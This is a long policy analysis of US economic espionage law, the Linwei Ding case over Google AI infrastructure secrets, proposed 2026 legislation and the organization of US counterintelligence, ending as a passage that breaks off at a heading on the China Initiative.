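Prosecutors charged Julius Rosenberg under the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects information relating to the national defense. Courts have generally taken that to mean military information that the government keeps secret. A company's chip design or drug formula usually fell outside the Act, even if the buyer was a foreign government.

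Until 1996, federal prosecutors had to pursue economic espionage under laws written for other crimes. One, from 1934, made it a crime to move stolen goods across state lines. Prosecutors could use it against an engineer who walked out with a blueprint, but in 1991 a federal appeals court held that computer source code did not count as goods, so the law was of little use against someone who had only copied a program. State laws mostly let the company sue, which helped little once the engineer and the files had left the country.

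When the Cold War ended, foreign intelligence services, including some friendly ones, put more effort into obtaining commercial secrets. FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in 1996 that the bureau was investigating suspected economic espionage involving 23 countries. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act that October.

### Two crimes

The 1996 Act created two crimes, both of which apply only to trade secrets. A trade secret is business or technical information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Model weights on a guarded server and an unpublished training method would both qualify, but a rival who works out the method independently has done nothing wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether collecting a model's answers in bulk counts as theft.

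| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Trade secret theft (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly taking, copying, sending, receiving or possessing the secret without authorization, or attempting or conspiring to do so | The same, if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Intent | Intending or knowing that the offense will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Intending to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intending or knowing that this will injure the owner |
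| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organization | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A company, like a ministry or a laboratory, can be a foreign instrumentality. The test is whether it is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government, as the law firm Sidley quotes it in *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A state-owned chipmaker clearly meets this test and a start-up with only private investors does not, but many Chinese technology companies are in between, with a city grant or a minority investment from a state fund. The Act sets no percentage at which such support becomes substantial.

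### What Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centers where it trains AI models. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Within a year he had moved 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages by the government's estimate, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Accounts of the case often give a lower figure of about 2,000 pages, which probably refers to those 105 documents.

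The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They did not include the weights of a finished model. The files would have been most useful to someone trying to build a large training system, which Ding told investors he would do.

While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

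Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023. He told a company investigator that he had kept the files as a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He resigned less than three weeks later. When Google then learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, it searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. A former intern had been swiping Ding's badge at a Google office, which made it look as if he was at work while he was in China. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and arrested him in March. By then the first files had been in his personal account for more than a year and a half.

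### What the jury decided, and what the judge undid

Prosecutors charged seven counts of each crime, one for each category of secret. Ding first argued that he could not have committed economic espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument, holding that the statute does not require such sponsorship, although the word "espionage" in its title may suggest it does. Someone who steals on his own initiative can therefore be guilty if he means to benefit a foreign state.

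At trial the government relied on the talent program application and on evidence that Ding had hoped to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese state. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, said there was no evidence that Ding had meant to use the documents for his start-up or for Beijing. Fondo told the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

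Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported. But on August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage, because the evidence that he had intended or known that China's government would benefit was too weak for any reasonable jury to convict.

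Much of the problem was timing. The uploads that prosecutors presented as the theft ended in April 2023, but the evidence of Ding's interest in state partners dated from September 2023 onward. After the trial, prosecutors argued that his download of the same files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the theft to the jury that way. Fondo said that prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences", and he may well be right, because the statute also covers possessing a secret that you know is stolen.

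Judge Chhabria's second reason is less convincing. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and concluded that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But a government that buys a working supercomputer benefits from it, even if the seller only wants the money. Chhabria's point about Ding's clumsiness is stronger. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the defense lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), notes that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent.

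On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

The acquittal removed the counts with the highest maximum penalties, but it does not explain such a short sentence, since each remaining count allowed up to ten years. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking Google's self-driving car secrets as he left for Uber, an American rival (Fortune, 2020). Chenguang Gong, an engineer, got 46 months on a single count of trade secret theft after transferring more than 3,600 files from a company developing missile-detection technology, according to the Justice Department. Judges have wide discretion in sentencing for this lesser crime, and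 their sentences vary widely.

### Why there are so few cases

Prosecutors first won a conviction for economic espionage at trial in 2009, 13 years after the Act passed. The defendant was Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who had kept hundreds of thousands of pages of aerospace documents at home.

Many thefts never reach a prosecutor. A company that reports one may alarm its customers and investors, lose business in China, and hand control of the matter to the FBI. Its engineers will spend months helping the government, and its security staff will have to explain in court why nobody noticed sooner. Google reported Ding, and its employees testified, but a small start-up that is raising money might prefer to quietly fire an engineer who stole from it.

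A trial also puts the secrets at risk again. The Act requires judges to protect them and lets the government appeal immediately if a judge orders their disclosure. But the defendant has a right to a public trial and to see the evidence against him, and the jury in Ding's case had to examine more than 100 Google documents. Prosecutors can sometimes avoid the problem by charging an attempt or a conspiracy. In a 1998 case about a cancer drug, a federal appeals court held that prosecutors bringing those charges need not prove that the information was really a trade secret, so the defense had no right to see all of it. This approach works much better when the FBI catches a buyer in a sting than when the real files have already been taken.

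Proving a link to a foreign state is harder still, because the records and witnesses are usually in that state, and it can take many years. For example, Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, allegedly paid a California engineer named Walter Liew to obtain DuPont's method of making a white pigment. Liew's contracts with Pangang and its subsidiaries were worth about $28 million. A court sentenced Liew to 15 years in 2014, but Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly delivered the summons, and then claimed immunity as an arm of the Chinese state. The government defeated the immunity claim, and the trial began on July 7, 2026. Six days later, prosecutors permanently dropped the charges without giving a reason. The law firm Sidley points to the difficulty of proving cross-border conduct that was decades old.

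Prosecutors do sometimes succeed. They won a 20-year sentence against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had recruited aviation engineers, after luring him to Belgium. The link to the state was easy to prove because he worked for it. Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, was not an intelligence officer, but a jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage with turbine technology, and the Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict. Prosecutors had evidence that his business partners in China were dealing with state institutions. The conspiracy charge probably helped too, because it covers an agreement that lasts for months or years, whereas Ding's prosecutors had to prove his intent on the days he uploaded files.

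### Sanctions without a trial

Civil suits and prosecutions often fail when the people who benefit from a theft are abroad, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, lets the government act against them without going to court. It requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a serious enough threat to the country's security or economy.

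The State Department first used this law in February 2026. Peter Williams, an Australian working for a US defense contractor, had stolen eight hacking tools that reached a Russian broker known as Operation Zero. The broker openly advertises to customers that include the Russian government, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). Williams had pleaded guilty to trade secret theft rather than economic espionage, even though the Russian state was a likely beneficiary.

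In October the department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their debt. Two months earlier, a judge had found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the sanctions law does not require a state link. The government can therefore punish companies that receive stolen secrets with much less proof. But the sanctions will not hurt a company much if it never wanted American money, and a company that did nothing wrong cannot argue its case to a jury.

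### The Senate's 2026 bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee's annual intelligence bill, S. 4615, would broaden criminal laws. The committee approved it 14–3 on May 20, 2026, which placed it on the Senate's calendar, and published a report on it on August 5. To become law, the bill would need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. Congress often folds the annual intelligence bill into the defense bill, where a change to criminal law may get little separate debate.

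Section 808 would remove the time limit for prosecuting people who deliver defense secrets to a foreign government. The limit is usually ten years, although cases that can carry the death penalty already have none. The change makes sense for that kind of espionage, since Venona exposed Soviet spies years after they had passed on their secrets. But it would not help most AI companies, because the bill would keep the five-year limit for economic espionage and trade secret theft. A foreign service could easily keep an engineer's theft hidden for longer than that.

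Section 811 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) makes several changes to trade secret law.

- It would extend both crimes to conduct abroad whenever the victim is an American person or company, or the thief used American communications or financial infrastructure. At present, when the conduct is abroad, either the offender must be American or some act must take place in the United States. A Chinese citizen who copied files in an American company's Beijing office, and never contacted anyone in the United States, would fall under the new rule.
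- It would create a crime of knowingly sending a trade secret out of the country without authorization, with up to five years in prison and a $5 million fine.
- It would punish anyone who solicits either crime, or tries to persuade someone to commit it, with up to ten years in prison.

The last of these would help against recruiters who approach an engineer and fail. The crime of sending a secret abroad is much too broad as written. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the sender meant to harm the owner or help anyone else. An engineer who emailed herself confidential slides to finish on a trip to Toronto, knowing that company policy forbade it, could be guilty. The penalties are also odd, since she would face five years and a colleague who persuaded her to do it would face ten.

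Section 811 would also change what prosecutors must prove for economic espionage. The committee left this change out of its published summary. Prosecutors could show that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would give a foreign government, instrumentality or agent "any advantage", rather than a benefit, or that it would "injure or disadvantage in any way the United States". The second option requires no foreign recipient. Suppose an engineer steals a model's weights and posts them online because she thinks no single country should control the technology. She could be charged with economic espionage if prosecutors showed she knew that the United States would lose its lead as a result. Her theft would be serious and perhaps dangerous, but it is odd to call it espionage when she has given the weights to everyone.

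### One stolen file under section 810

Section 810 would make every organization domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea a foreign instrumentality, whoever owns it. (Section 811 contains the same change again, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose an engineer at an American AI company copies a file describing an unpublished training method and takes it to a new job at a start-up in Shenzhen. The start-up is owned by private investors and has no state funding, and no official has ever asked it for anything.

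Under present law she has committed trade secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the file was a trade secret, that she meant someone other than its owner to profit from it, and that she knew this would hurt her old employer. She faces up to ten years in prison. A charge of economic espionage would require showing that she intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit, and nothing in this example shows that. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China "is not the government of China".

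Under section 810, the start-up would be a foreign instrumentality because of its location. Prosecutors would probably prove the theft with evidence that she meant to help her new employer, and the same evidence would also prove economic espionage. Her maximum sentence would rise to 15 years and her maximum fine from $250,000 to $5 million. If she had taken the same file to a start-up in Paris, she would face only the theft charge.

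The new definition would probably have saved Ding's convictions, since the judge found overwhelming evidence that he meant to benefit Zhisuan. It would have made no difference in the Pangang case, where the defendant already belonged to the state. It also would not apply to thefts committed before it became law.

The best argument for the change is that private ownership means less in China than in most democracies. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a start-up with a valuable training method could hardly refuse if the security services asked for it. The engineer's former employer is no better off if the state gets the method a year later instead of on the first day. American prosecutors cannot subpoena records in Shenzhen to find out whether the state got the method, so companies that hide their state ties well benefit from the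 present rule.

But a company that a government can pressure is not necessarily part of that government, and section 810 would remove the only element that separates a spy from an employee who steals for money. It would also produce strange results. The Shanghai subsidiary of an American carmaker would count as a foreign instrumentality, while a Chinese-run start-up with a parent company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands, a common structure, might not if the parent received the stolen file.

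The heavier charge would fall mostly on engineers with ties to China, because they are the most likely to get job offers there or start companies with old classmates. Some would be thieves, but others would be people who kept old notes when they changed jobs. Facing 15 years instead of ten would give them a strong reason to plead guilty, even with a decent defense. Chhabria, who allowed the case against Ding to go to trial, said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The Justice Department had already ended its China Initiative in 2022 after complaints of ethnic bias.

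FISA has its own definitions, so Section 810 would not make the Shenzhen start-up a foreign power under that law or make it easier to get a FISA wiretap on the engineer. The FBI can already ask a judge for a criminal wiretap in a trade secret theft case, so the new definition would add little to its ability to investigate.

It would not add much to the punishment of an ordinary thief either. Ding's sentence was about a tenth of the maximum for a single count of theft, so a higher maximum would probably not have changed it. Federal sentencing guidelines already recommend more time for a thief who knew or intended that a secret would leave the country, and still more if he meant to benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Congress could enlarge the first increase without deciding that every company in China is an arm of the state. If it wants to make state ties easier to prove,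 it could specify how much government ownership or funding is enough. An engineer with a job offer from Shenzhen could then also tell whether the law would treat the company as tied to the state.

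## Who leads US counterintelligence, from 2001 to 2026

Congress has passed several laws against stealing secrets for a foreign power, but it has never put one official in charge of catching the people who do it. The FBI leads at home and the CIA abroad, while the armed services and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) have their own responsibilities. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) coordinates their work, but its director can't give any of them orders. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee proposed a new center that could, and the FBI objected.

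### How the law divides the work

The split between domestic and foreign counterintelligence dates from 1947, when Congress created the CIA and denied it "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". Lawmakers did not want the same agency to spy on foreigners and police Americans. If a CIA officer in Vienna learns that Russia has a source in a Texas laboratory, the CIA has to pass the lead to the FBI. Executive Order 12333 keeps this division and makes the CIA responsible for coordinating counterintelligence outside the country.

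The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own agents, who investigate espionage by service members and some of the civilians who work with them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) cannot arrest anyone. It passes a case to the FBI or a military service when a contractor's report points to espionage.

These agencies have sometimes been slow to share information with each other. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, and at least ten of the CIA's Soviet sources died as a result. The CIA looked into the losses for years before it fully involved the FBI, which arrested Ames in 1994. Congress then required agencies to tell the FBI immediately of any sign that classified information had reached a foreign power. That requirement does not cover a private company's trade secrets.

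### A coordinator without command

After Ames's arrest, the Clinton administration set up a small National Counterintelligence Center to get the agencies to share information. In his last weeks in office, President Clinton signed a directive replacing it with a National Counterintelligence Executive, who would set priorities for the whole government. The White House announced the directive in January 2001. About six weeks later, the FBI arrested one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, who had spied for Moscow on and off since 1979.

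The Counterintelligence Enhancement Act of 2002 wrote the new office into law. It directed the executive to assess foreign intelligence threats, write a national strategy and review how well agencies followed it. But under the Act the office could not run investigations or operations, and it had no good way to make the FBI or CIA follow the strategy. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence failures still found American counterintelligence fragmented and only marginally effective.

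By then, Congress had placed the National Counterintelligence Executive under the new Director of National Intelligence. In 2014 the Director merged the executive's office with others that handled security policy and insider threats to form the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). The center had a broader job, but its power over other agencies hardly changed.

The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2022 that the NCSC lacked a clear mission and sufficient authority and resources. Foreign services now wanted secrets from companies, universities and civilian agencies, but the government had organized its counterintelligence mainly to protect the military and the intelligence agencies. Coordination is also harder because there is no agreement on whether cyber threats count as counterintelligence, so an agency can always reply that a problem is really cybersecurity.

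### A suspected spy at a company without classified contracts

Suppose a start-up that trains frontier models discovers that an engineer has copied notes on a training method and keeps having dinner with a visiting consultant. The company has no classified contracts. It can search its own laptops and logs, question the engineer and suspend him, but it has no way to find out who really employs the consultant. No general federal law requires it to report its suspicion to a counterintelligence agency. If it wants help, several agencies could each provide some.

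| Agency | What it could do | Where its authority stops |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Question people, watch the engineer, seek a wiretap and make an arrest | It needs a judge's approval for the wiretap and enough evidence for the arrest |
| DCSA | Offer general advice | It oversees contractors that hold classified material, and this company holds none |
| NCSC | Explain how foreign services recruit engineers | It may not investigate |
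| CIA | Ask its sources abroad about the consultant and pass the answers to the FBI | It has no police powers or internal security role |
| NSA | Look for the consultant's employer in foreign communications and advise on hackers | It may not use Section 702 to target the engineer or anyone else in the United States |
| Commerce Department | Investigate an illegal export if the notes describe controlled technology | It has no export case if the rules do not cover the notes |

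The company should call the FBI, as a competent lawyer could easily advise. Combining what different agencies know about the consultant is harder. The CIA might know him under another name, while the Commerce Department might have refused his employer a licence for AI chips. Neither would necessarily know that he was having dinner with an engineer in San Francisco. The NCSC's director can ask agencies to share information, but cannot compel the FBI to open its case files.

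The US government knows it has neglected AI companies. In June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in work with leading AI firms on counterintelligence, and told the NCSC and FBI to write a joint strategy for outreach. These efforts should make it easier for the start-up to find someone to call, but they don't settle who decides what to do if the agencies disagree.

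### The SECURE Act of 2025

Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to give one official that decision. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains his plan as Title III of H.R. 5167, the SECURE Act. It would have established a National Counterintelligence Center, reusing the name of the 1994 body but with much more power. The center would sit within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Senate would confirm its director. The director could:

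- carry out counterintelligence activities, or order the head of any intelligence agency to carry them out;
- require an agency to get the director's agreement before it acts;
- see all of an agency's counterintelligence information, including investigative and operational files;
- place a liaison officer inside each agency;
- set an annual budget for a national counterintelligence program, after consulting the agencies.

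Agencies would have to notify the center promptly of every counterintelligence investigation they opened and every arrest they planned. The center would run its own polygraph program, keep a central system of information on foreign intelligence threats, and set procedures for watchlists and vetting. Its outreach would include private companies.

In the start-up's case, the FBI would have to tell the center that it was investigating the engineer. The center's director could order the CIA to find out more about the consultant, and could tell the FBI not to question the engineer until that was done, which the FBI could refuse to do at present. The director might prefer to let the dinners continue, with the engineer's cooperation, and mislead the consultant.

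The bill was less clear about what would happen if the FBI wanted to arrest the engineer anyway. It required notice of an arrest rather than permission, and it did not change the Attorney General's power to prosecute. But the director could argue that the arrest was itself a counterintelligence activity that needed agreement. Such a dispute would probably go to the White House, as serious disputes between the FBI and CIA do today.

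Crawford's bill would also have added "deter, disrupt, investigate, exploit" to Congress's narrow definition of counterintelligence. Supporters thought the new verbs would encourage agencies to run operations against foreign services instead of waiting to catch their recruits. The House Intelligence Committee collected endorsements, many of them from former military counterintelligence officers. David Turner, who had worked in Army intelligence, complained of overlapping roles and "no single mission commander". Shawn Michaud, a former Army agent, said the country had never had anyone at the top who could direct counterintelligence toward a particular goal.

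One of the people quoted, the former CIA officer Charles Faddis, agreed with the aim but asked who would run the operations. He thought the FBI did not know how to do this kind of work and the CIA had "lost its edge". His judgment of both agencies is rather sweeping, but his question is a good one. A new center could give orders on its first day, but it would need years to train people who could run a double agent, and until then it would depend on the agencies it was supposed to command.

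The FBI told Congress in October 2025 that it "strongly" opposed the plan, according to Political Wire's *FBI Opposes Gabbard Role in Counterintelligence* (2025), which summarizes a New York Times report. The bureau argued in its letter that the bill would move decisions to people who neither ran counterintelligence operations nor knew the threats in detail. Other agencies shared some of its concern about giving a larger role to Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence.

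The FBI was defending its own authority, but it also had a practical point. Whoever delays an arrest should understand what the suspect might take in the meantime, and an agent who has followed the engineer for six months knows more about that than an official who read about him last week. But the same agent may know nothing about a CIA operation that the arrest would ruin. The SECURE Act would have fixed that problem, but it risked leaving the decision to someone who knew less about the suspect.

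### What Congress passed, and the bills for 2027

Congress enacted the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill as part of the annual defense law, but negotiators dropped the proposed National Counterintelligence Center. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which both intelligence committees agreed on, instead assigns tasks to individual agencies. The FBI must assess the risks to commercial spaceports, and the Director of National Intelligence must assess those to NASA. The Energy Department's counterintelligence office must set up a way for employees to report travel to certain countries, and the Treasury Department's counterintelligence office must help protect that department's networks. These tasks are sensible, but they don't change how authority is divided among the agencies.

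The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would place an Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office inside the Commerce Department, under the NCSC's director. Commerce is an obvious target for foreign intelligence services because it decides who may buy advanced American chips. Its licensing office holds companies' confidential technical details, and someone they recruited there could tell a smuggler which shell companies had attracted attention. The department currently has to protect this information while also promoting trade.

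The same bill would end Senate confirmation for the NCSC's director. It would also deny the Director of National Intelligence police and subpoena powers, in nearly the same words Congress used about the CIA in 1947. The House's SECURE Act would have let a center within that Director's office investigate Americans suspected of spying, so the two committees have taken opposite approaches to the office's powers.

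Senator Ron Wyden voted against the Senate bill. He called the Commerce office "a wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion of the Intelligence Community", and objected that the bill would end Senate confirmation for the NCSC's director while giving that director a new office to run. The bill would also end confirmation for the head of the National Counterterrorism Center and for the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Wyden finds the change for the lawyers especially troubling because they advise on secret activities that might be illegal.

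His argument about the NCSC is strong. Confirmation hearings let senators ask a nominee in public how a Commerce office would treat the companies whose secrets it sees. But the Senate did not confirm an NCSC director until 2020, and the center had no confirmed director from early 2021 until September 2023. Ending confirmation would allow the job to be filled faster, but it would worsen the director's main weakness, a lack of standing, and make the director even easier for the FBI and CIA to ignore.

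Wyden also proposed an amendment to bar intelligence agency contractors from selling location data on intelligence officers. A foreign service could use such data to find out where an officer lives and whom she meets, without recruiting anyone. The committee rejected the amendment 9–8, along party lines. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich also complained that the majority had refused to debate certain classified activities, which they could not describe in public.

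The House committee's 2027 bill is more modest than the SECURE Act. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers federal contracting, reports that the bill would improve information sharing between the NCSC and state and local governments, and fund training for counterintelligence staff. It would also make the FBI show more clearly how it divides its funds between counterterrorism and counterintelligence. That could be quite useful, because Congress cannot easily tell whether the FBI is neglecting foreign spies without seeing what it spends on counterintelligence.

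### Fewer spy hunters and a new task force

The Biden administration had tried to improve enforcement without changing who was in charge. In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brought prosecutors together with agents who investigate illegal exports. The Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* described a joint operation in more than 10 cities to keep advanced technology from hostile states. The arrangement suited cases in which theft by an engineer was part of the same effort as smuggling.

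By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought 25 criminal cases, including the one against Linwei Ding. IANS, citing six people interviewed by The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration later disbanded it. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. It is hard to say how much the strike force achieved, because ordinary prosecutors would have brought some of the cases without it. But it gave agents in both departments a reason to talk to each other regularly.

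The FBI has meanwhile lost many of the people who would answer the start-up's call. Counterintelligence teams in some offices have shrunk by as much as half, according to *FBI counterintelligence squads are now severely understaffed, as threats only grow* (Lucas, 2026). At a House hearing in July 2026, members cited an FBI figure of one new China-related counterintelligence investigation about every 12 hours, or roughly 730 a year. Some will find nothing, but agents can't know which until they investigate. A squad at half strength has to let some leads wait, and an engineer with a job offer abroad may leave before agents reach his.

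In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose name follows President Trump's order that agencies call AI "super intelligence". Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reported that it will target foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or companies that use AI for fraud. It will also absorb the unit that challenges state AI laws in court. The department has not announced the task force's staffing or cost.

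The new task force does not really replace the strike force. Fraud cases and lawsuits against states could easily take up most of its time, and neither requires knowledge of how foreign intelligence services recruit engineers. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026), in coordination with the task force, announced guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. Prosecutors need such guidance, but it may make companies more wary of calling the FBI, because a start-up that reports a suspected spy will have to explain its security failures to a department that might later prosecute it for something else.

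The task force will be the Justice Department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton leads. Clayton is also the Director of National Intelligence, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that he took charge of AI policy at the White House in October. The NCSC is part of his office. He therefore has some influence over nearly every part of the effort to protect AI, though he cannot order the FBI to delay an arrest. His jobs may also conflict, because an official who wants American companies to sell more AI abroad may not welcome a warning from his counterintelligence staff about one of the buyers.

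### State counterintelligence units

Some states want to do some counterintelligence work themselves. Daniel Alvarez, a Republican state representative, told the House hearing in July about HB 945, his bill to create a counterintelligence and counterterrorism unit within Florida's state police agency. Eliot Bostar, a Democratic state senator, described a Nebraska bill that would make agents of foreign adversaries register with the state. Legis1, which tracks legislation, reported that fusion centers, the state and local offices that share intelligence with federal agencies, are also moving toward counterintelligence. States set up these centers after the September 11, 2001, attacks, mainly to prevent terrorism. Their national association now has a subcommittee on counterintelligence.

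State police can be useful because they know local businesses and universities, and a detective may hear about a consultant's strange approach to an engineer that the FBI never hears about. But the rest of such a case is usually abroad, where Florida has no sources. A state unit also cannot apply for a FISA wiretap. It might question the engineer without knowing that the FBI was already watching him, and so warn both him and the consultant.

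The ACLU of Florida objected that officials could use HB 945 to suppress protected speech. The concern was reasonable, because the bill as introduced defined adversaries partly by their views and opinions. The Attorney General's guidelines forbid FBI agents to investigate someone only for political speech, but they do not bind state police. A Florida unit would need equivalent limits in state law and someone outside the unit to check that officers obeyed them.

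Legis1 reported that critics of the state plans would rather see the federal government restore its own counterintelligence staff. That is probably a better way to spend public money on protecting AI companies. Most of the largest AI companies are in California, and one experienced FBI squad in San Francisco would help them more than new units in several other states. But state legislators cannot hire FBI agents, so it is understandable that they are trying to use their own police.

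### Central command or divided authority

The Ames case is the best argument for central command. Someone who could see both the CIA's and the FBI's files, and make the two agencies work together, might have caught him years earlier. Such a person might also catch the start-up's engineer sooner if the CIA knew who the consultant was and the FBI did not.

Hanssen's case, however, illustrates the risks of centralizing counterintelligence. The FBI controlled most of the hunt for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, and it became convinced that the spy was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. The CIA put Kelley on leave for well over a year while Hanssen kept working. Hanssen also searched the FBI's computer system to see whether anyone was investigating him. If one center directs every investigation, its mistakes will affect all of them, and a mole who gets into its files will learn about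 all of them. The SECURE Act's central information system would have been one of the best targets for spies in Washington.

A center with the power to see files and settle disputes would deal with much of the problem in the Ames case. It would not need to run investigations or hold every operational detail in one database. The FBI could keep its agents and its power to arrest, and the center's director could take a dispute between two agencies to the president with evidence from both. Congress would have to give the center a legal right to see files, because voluntary sharing has not worked very well since 2001.

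Dividing authority among agencies protects liberty less than people sometimes assume. The FBI ran COINTELPRO alone, and the existence of a separate CIA did not help the activists whose marriages and jobs the FBI attacked. They needed a judge or a congressional committee that knew what the bureau was doing. A Senate-confirmed director who was notified of every investigation could provide some of that outside scrutiny, if the job included protecting the people under investigation as well as catching spies.

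The division between foreign intelligence and domestic policing still matters. Under the SECURE Act, the Director of National Intelligence's subordinates could have read the FBI's file on any American the FBI suspected of spying, including those it later cleared. Presidents choose that Director and can fire him at will, and the current one also has political responsibilities for AI. An AI engineer who had criticized the administration would have reason to worry about who was reading his file. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the center case summaries with Americans' names removed, and requiring a written reason before anyone there learned the names.

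## The China Initiative and its aftermath, from 2018

On November 1, 2018, Jeff Sessions, President Trump's first attorney general, started the China Initiative, a program that focused the Justice Department's counterintelligence work on China. It ran until February 2022. People who argue about how to protect American technology still cite it, either as a time when the government took the threat seriously or as a warning about how suspicion can harm researchers.

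### What Sessions ordered

John Demers, who ran the department's National Security Division, led the program with a senior FBI official and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors for their districts. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Session’s China Initiative Fact Sheet* (2018) listed ten goals. The first was to find important trade secret cases and give them enough staff. The second was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defense industry whom China had drawn into passing on technology. Other goals concerned unregistered foreign agents, foreign investment and telecommunications suppliers.

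The department had grounds for singling out China. The Department of Justice (2020) reported that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That figure partly reflects where the FBI was looking. On the day he launched the program, Sessions also announced charges against Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, and UMC, a Taiwanese one, over memory-chip designs taken from the American company Micron. The case fit the program's first goal. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024.

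### From stolen secrets to grant forms

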